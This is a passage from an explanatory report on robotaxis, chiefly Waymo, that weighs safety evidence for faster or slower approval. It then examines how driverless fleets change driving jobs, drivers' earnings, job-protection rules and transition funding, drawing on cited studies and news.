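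The same problem arises when the cars drive in new conditions. Waymo's data on 127 million miles of driving end in September 2025, two months before the company opened freeway rides to the public. The data are strong evidence of how the cars perform on city streets, but they include almost no evidence of how the cars handle closed freeway lanes at 65 mph.

### Faster or slower?

The case for faster approval starts from the harm human drivers do. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. If driverless cars really have 90% fewer serious crashes, a year's delay means avoidable deaths and injuries. Kalra and Groves argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), also for RAND, that this holds even for a modest improvement. They modelled many possible futures and found that introducing automated vehicles when they are 10% safer than human drivers usually saves more lives over the decades than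 waiting until they are nearly perfect. This is partly because systems improve through use. Waymo's trouble with closed lanes supports that point, because years of testing had not fixed the problem and a large public service exposed it repeatedly.

The benefit depends on which trips the cars replace. A robotaxi probably prevents crashes when it takes home a drunk person who would otherwise have driven, but it adds a car to the road when its passenger would otherwise have taken the train. An early permit for a company with a poor system saves nobody, so the argument supports quick approval only for companies that can show good results.

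People who want slower approval can point out that a driver who misreads a row of cones endangers one work crew, while the same software error in 4,488 vehicles can repeat at any closure in the country until somebody stops it. The road workers near Burlingame had not agreed to help Waymo learn, and they gain little from a lower average crash rate if their own risk goes up. There is also a practical argument for patience, since Cruise lost its permit and its riders' trust after its crash, and a bad enough failure could set back better companies too.

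Much of the disagreement depends on how quickly an authority can detect a problem and withdraw its approval. If a regulator learns of failures within days and can bar the cars from one type of road, an early permit carries limited risk. If it has to wait for a crash and then choose between a warning and a shutdown, caution makes more sense. California has moved towards the first position, which justifies approving good street services fairly quickly, but not a quick return to the freeways. Waymo has now corrected the same kind of fault twice without ending it, so a third fix should have to handle several hundred real road closures, with a person ready at the wheel, before the cars return to freeways without a driver.

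## What happens to driving jobs, and what work takes their place?

Waymo puts trained employees behind the wheel to test its cars on California's freeways, and those jobs will end if the tests succeed. Other jobs will last as long as the fleet does, because people have to answer the cars' requests, retrieve them when they get stuck, clean and charge them, and repair their sensors. Taxi drivers or their mechanics used to do most of this work, but the people doing it now are not necessarily former taxi drivers, and there are probably far fewer of them.

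### The staff behind a driverless fleet

*Shifting, Not Shrinking?* (2023), by Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston of George Washington University, traces where a taxi driver's tasks go when the car drives itself. The researchers took 11 robotaxi rides and interviewed 13 experts familiar with six companies' operations. They found that a service technician now cleans and refuels the car, starts its software and downloads its data. A remote worker answers riders' questions and helps the car, and a field agent goes out to incidents. Software had largely taken over dispatching and payment while taxis still had drivers.

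The table lists the main kinds of work. A dash means that no reliable public figure is available.

| Work | Who does it | Full-time staff per 1,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Remote assistants | About 98 (Waymo, February 2026) |
| Repairs and upgrades | Mechanics, some trained on sensors and computers | 65 (industry estimate) |
| Cleaning and charging | Depot workers | – |
| Vehicle recovery | Field agents and towing firms | – |
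| Mapping | Staff who survey new areas and update maps | – |
| Customer support | Call-centre and in-car support staff | – |

The first figure is based on Waymo having 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles. Filling those positions day and night takes 294 people working 40 hours a week, or about one employee for every ten cars.

The second estimate, from *Opportunity AV* (2024) by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, is that 1,000 automated vehicles require 190 jobs, including 95 in development and production and 30 in distribution. Those 125 jobs are a poor measure of new employment because ordinary taxis also need people to build and deliver them.

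Depots are harder to compare. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Waymo's largest depot yet was due to open in Nashville in October 2026 with about 70 full-time workers, but it doesn't give the number of cars they will look after. Some of this work may not last either. One expert told Kaplan's team that cars could eventually drive themselves to the charger and through the car wash.

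### From one job to several

Salvador's August 2026 article in Market Business News, *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, draws on two studies by the same team. The newer one, *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2026), combines government data on occupations with observations, interviews and documents. It describes three patterns of change, in which companies distribute one role's tasks among several workers, consolidate tasks into a new or larger role, or add roles that support the automation, which the researchers call scaffolding. A driver's job would be distributed, for example, if part of it went to a cleaner and part to a remote assistant. The study explains how work is reorganised but does not estimate how many people the industry will employ.

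In *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (2024), Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston used observations, documents and 27 expert interviews to compare a traditional taxi service with a robotaxi service. In their cost model, shifting from traditional taxis to robotaxis reduces frontline jobs by 57% to 76%. This forecast depends on the staffing levels they assumed.

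The model also shows wages shifting upwards, but drivers as a group can still lose pay and jobs. Suppose three support workers earning $25 an hour replace ten drivers earning $18. The average wage rises by 39%, but total pay falls from $180 an hour to $75, and the service has seven fewer jobs.

### More jobs, but fewer per trip

Waymo provided about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). About 4,460 ride-hailing drivers could provide the same number of rides if each completed two trips an hour and worked 40 hours a week.

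Waymo had roughly 2,100 cars around San Francisco and Los Angeles that autumn. If it employed 400 support workers per 1,000 cars, well over twice the two figures in the table combined, that would create 840 new jobs. But each worker would support 425 trips a week instead of 80, so each trip would require 81% less labour. With 900 support workers per 1,000 cars, the reduction would still be about 58%.

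Whether total employment falls depends on the share of robotaxi trips that replace rides with a paid driver. With 840 support workers, the fleet would employ more people than it displaces only if that share were below about one in five. Lower fares could attract people who would otherwise have walked or stayed at home. So far, though, robotaxi rides cost more than ordinary ride-hailing in the United States and China, according to International Energy Agency findings that Salvador reports.

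Price also affects how quickly drivers lose work. Using a cost model, Kaplan found that robotaxis were cheaper to run than traditional taxis, but that their competitiveness depended most on how heavily companies used them. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars in California now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Waymo pays no driver for those miles, but they wear out an expensive car without earning a fare.

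### Delivery robots in Seoul

A payroll count misses work that a company passes to people it doesn't employ. The clearest evidence comes from food-delivery robots on pavements. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), Cheon and Shin spent more than 120 hours over two weeks in two districts of Seoul. They walked alongside robots and interviewed the robots' field operators, the owners and staff of 15 businesses, and more than 30 people who regularly shared the streets with the robots.

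Field operators with controllers followed the food delivery robots, which appeared to travel alone. The operators wore casual clothes and face masks. Each morning they drove the robots to their waiting places and fixed problems on the way. They hid in nearby buildings while customers collected their food, and came out only if someone struggled. Cheon and Shin call this arrangement "staged autonomy".

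Shop staff took over other parts of a delivery rider's job. A rider comes in to pick up the order, but with a robot, an employee has to carry the order out and load it. If the order doesn't fit, the employee splits it and calls a second robot. Staff also have to watch a separate app, which beeps until they open the robot's lid. One worker was alone at the counter while this went on. Some owners still liked the robots because they brought publicity and spared them arguments with riders, but some refused robot orders at busy times.

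Cheon and Shin conclude that the robots reconfigure labour rather than replace it. Their observations show convincingly that work moved, but they did not measure how many hours it took before and after the robots were introduced. Both districts were also government-supported test areas. One building manager recognised a "test day" by the young man following the robot, which suggests that the robots sometimes travelled without an escort.

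Most robotaxis no longer have an employee following them, so the field operators resemble safety drivers more than the staff of a mature fleet. The shop workers' experience applies better to robotaxis. Passengers already load their own bags and firefighters move stalled cars, and the company doesn't pay for their time. If a driverless car delivers groceries, someone at the shop will have to load them and someone at the destination will have to come out and collect them. The 81% reduction in the example above leaves out all of this work, but making up for the 3,620 missing jobs would take a lot of it, about 24 minutes per trip.

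### What has happened to drivers' earnings?

The best available measurements come from Gridwise, which tracks ride-hailing drivers' activity and pay. It compared five cities with robotaxis (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco) with the whole country. The trips-per-hour figures are from Gridwise Analytics (2026) and compare the last quarter of 2025 with the same quarter of 2024. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* gives the other figures, which are two-year changes.

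| Measure | Robotaxi cities | Nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| Trips per hour | −5.32% | −2.56% |
| Share of the fare that platforms keep | −17.6% | +6.9% |
| Bonus pay per trip | +186% | +41% |

For a driver who used to complete 80 trips a week, the difference in the first row is a modest loss of about two trips. The other two rows show changes that benefit drivers, with platforms such as Uber taking less and paying larger bonuses. Platforms may be competing harder for drivers or riders where Waymo operates, but they may also be responding to local rules or prices.

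Gridwise cautions that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these markets. The timing makes this harder because Waymo was already carrying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco before the data begin, and its Atlanta service opened only in June 2025. The data end in 2025, and Quartz reports that Waymo's trips quadrupled that year, so drivers may face more competition now.

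Averages can hide large losses. Some experienced drivers in Austin reported that their earnings had fallen by 30% to 40% in a year, according to The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, although Gridwise's data at the time showed only a small decline. Drivers who work downtown or near the airport may lose much more than those in the suburbs, and drivers who have lost income may be more willing to talk to a reporter. In Los Angeles, ride-hailing drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to further Gridwise data in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). Part of the fall in total pay reflects shorter hours, and it matters whether drivers chose to work less or couldn't find enough passengers.

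Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, says the company isn't taking human work and points to its need for technicians and operators (Burleigh, 2026). Her claim is hard to reconcile with the drop in trips for human drivers, unless the drop has another cause. A study involving Tunay Tunca of the University of Maryland also suggests that drivers have little to fear in the near term, because ride-hailing companies keep some advantages over robotaxis (WTOP's *How much do Uber and Lyft drivers need to fear robotaxis*, 2026). This forecast would not reassure a driver in Austin whose income has already dropped.

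There is little evidence yet of how driverless trucks affect truck drivers' jobs, and Aurora soon put observers back in its driverless trucks. Forecasts depend on how freight companies use the trucks. If driverless trucks run only between depots beside the highway, people will still drive the local stretches at each end. Those drivers could sleep at home, but each load would need fewer hours of human driving. Earlier work by Viscelli, cited by Kaplan and colleagues, set out several such scenarios and found that policy would largely shape what happened to truckers' jobs and pay.

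### Do drivers get the new jobs?

Some former drivers now service driverless cars. Landymore relays interviews with former Lyft drivers at a Nashville depot that Lyft runs for Waymo. Chauncy Thompson now inspects, charges and cleans cars and checks their tyres. He strongly prefers this to driving, partly because the hours are consistent. Jonathan Baines misses talking to passengers but likes the new work more. Lyft arranged the interviews, so these two may be happier than most. A depot worker interviewed for Reist's *Cleaning Up Poop* (2026) says human faeces are not the nastiest thing found on back seats.

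Former ride-hailing drivers were to fill about 35 jobs at Nashville's new depot, half of the total. London alone has nearly 15,000 black cab drivers and 105,000 private-hire drivers, according to The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026). Even if every depot gave drivers priority, most drivers would have to look for other work.

Location matters most for remote work, because a company can put its remote assistants almost anywhere, while depots have to be near the cars. About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines. For a driver in Los Angeles who would be good at the job, the nearest office may be in Arizona.

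Skills are less of a barrier for depot work, since drivers already look after their own cars. Remote assistance also suits people who know the roads and have a clean licence. Repairing sensors and computers takes more training, which some companies have worked with community colleges to provide. This training helps drivers who can afford to study, but those supporting a family on falling fares may not be able to.

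Pay is hard to compare because public figures for these jobs are scarce and many ride-hailing drivers pay for their own cars and fuel. A depot worker who earns the same hourly amount before expenses may well take home more.

Workers' employment status can improve. Uber and Lyft generally treat American drivers as independent contractors, whereas a robotaxi company owns its cars and needs workers at fixed times. Kaplan's team found that a robotaxi company is structured more like a traditional taxi company than a ride-hailing platform. But some companies hire depot workers through contractors, so even workers with steady shifts may not be employed by the robotaxi company.

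Depot jobs can replace some of the income from driving, but their fixed hours are a drawback for people who chose driving because they could start work after putting the children to bed. In Singapore, nearly 57,000 of about 71,000 regular platform workers drove taxis or private-hire cars in 2025. The Straits Times' *The jobs Singapore needs after the driverless revolution* (2026) argues that this work is a safety net for people who have lost a job or care for relatives.

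Aurora retrained some of its vehicle operators as remote assistants, which shows how workers can move into the new jobs. They already knew the trucks and routes and worked for the company, so Aurora didn't have to recruit them and they didn't have to persuade a new employer to hire them. But automation had also created their previous job, riding in test trucks. A long-haul driver at another freight company has the same commercial licence and perhaps more experience, but Aurora has no obligation to train that driver.

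### Requiring a person behind the wheel

The most direct way to protect driving jobs is to require companies to keep the driver. In September 2026, Minneapolis considered requiring a human behind the wheel of Waymo's cars. Safety was a big part of the case for the proposal, but protecting drivers' jobs was a bigger part, according to *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* (Hughes, 2026). California's legislature twice passed bills to require a trained person in heavy driverless trucks, with strong support from the Teamsters union, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024.

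Unions argue that a person can step in when the software fails, and that companies should not profit from automation while workers are left worse off. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes gives the first argument some support. Companies can answer that their cars already have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. They can also object that a driver can account for more than half the cost of a conventional taxi, so a robotaxi with somebody at the wheel would carry that cost on top of its sensors and computers. Many companies would probably stay away from places that required a driver, which would still protect existing drivers but create few jobs in robotaxis. Where companies did operate, the person at the wheel would mostly watch a car that seldom fails, a task people do badly.

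Disabled people have reasons to want service both with and without a driver. Advocates for blind people, including the National Federation of the Blind, have long supported automated cars that blind people can use independently. Under a rule like the one in Minneapolis, blind people could ride, but with a driver who may refuse a guide dog. Kaplan and colleagues note from a pilot programme that some women also prefer a car without a driver because taxi or ride-hailing drivers have assaulted them. However, an expert in their study said "very little technology" substitutes for people helping people. A rule that keeps an employee behind the wheel still doesn't require that employee to get out and help a wheelchair user.

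An attendant hired to help passengers would serve these riders better and need not be a driver. There may be some demand for such attendants. In a 2021 survey of 1,694 people around Washington, D.C., reported in Kaplan's dissertation *AI Behind the Wheel*, respondents were on average willing to pay extra for an automated ride only if an attendant was on board. But few of them could have tried a robotaxi by then, and preferences may change once people have.

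### Paying for the transition

Atlanta's ride-hailing drivers' union wants to slow Waymo's expansion. It has proposed banning robotaxi pick-ups at the airport and adding a fee of $0.50 to $1.00 to each robotaxi ride to fund training and other help for drivers moving to new jobs, according to Landymore (2026), in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*. The union bases its case on members' complaints and screenshots of their earnings, and concedes that it has no hard data on lost income.

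An airport ban on robotaxis would protect some of drivers' most dependable fares, but it would also deny robotaxis to travellers who prefer them. The fee is easier to defend because it raises more money as robotaxi rides increase and lets the service continue. However, it would not raise much per driver. The full-time driver in the earlier example provides 4,160 rides a year. If robotaxis took over all of them, the fee would raise between $2,080 and $4,160 a year, which would cover a short training course but fall far short of replacing the driver's income.

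Georgios Petropoulos of the University of Southern California has looked at how legislation could provide a broader safety net (USC Marshall's *The Driverless Future is Coming. Will a Safety Net Follow?*, 2025). Independent contractors in the United States often don't qualify for ordinary unemployment benefits, so a training fund alone would leave many drivers with nothing to live on while they train. Eligibility would also be hard to decide, because an unemployment office would not treat a driver who gets two fewer trips a week as having lost a job. A fund could instead compare drivers' earnings before and after robotaxis arrived, using records the platforms already hold.
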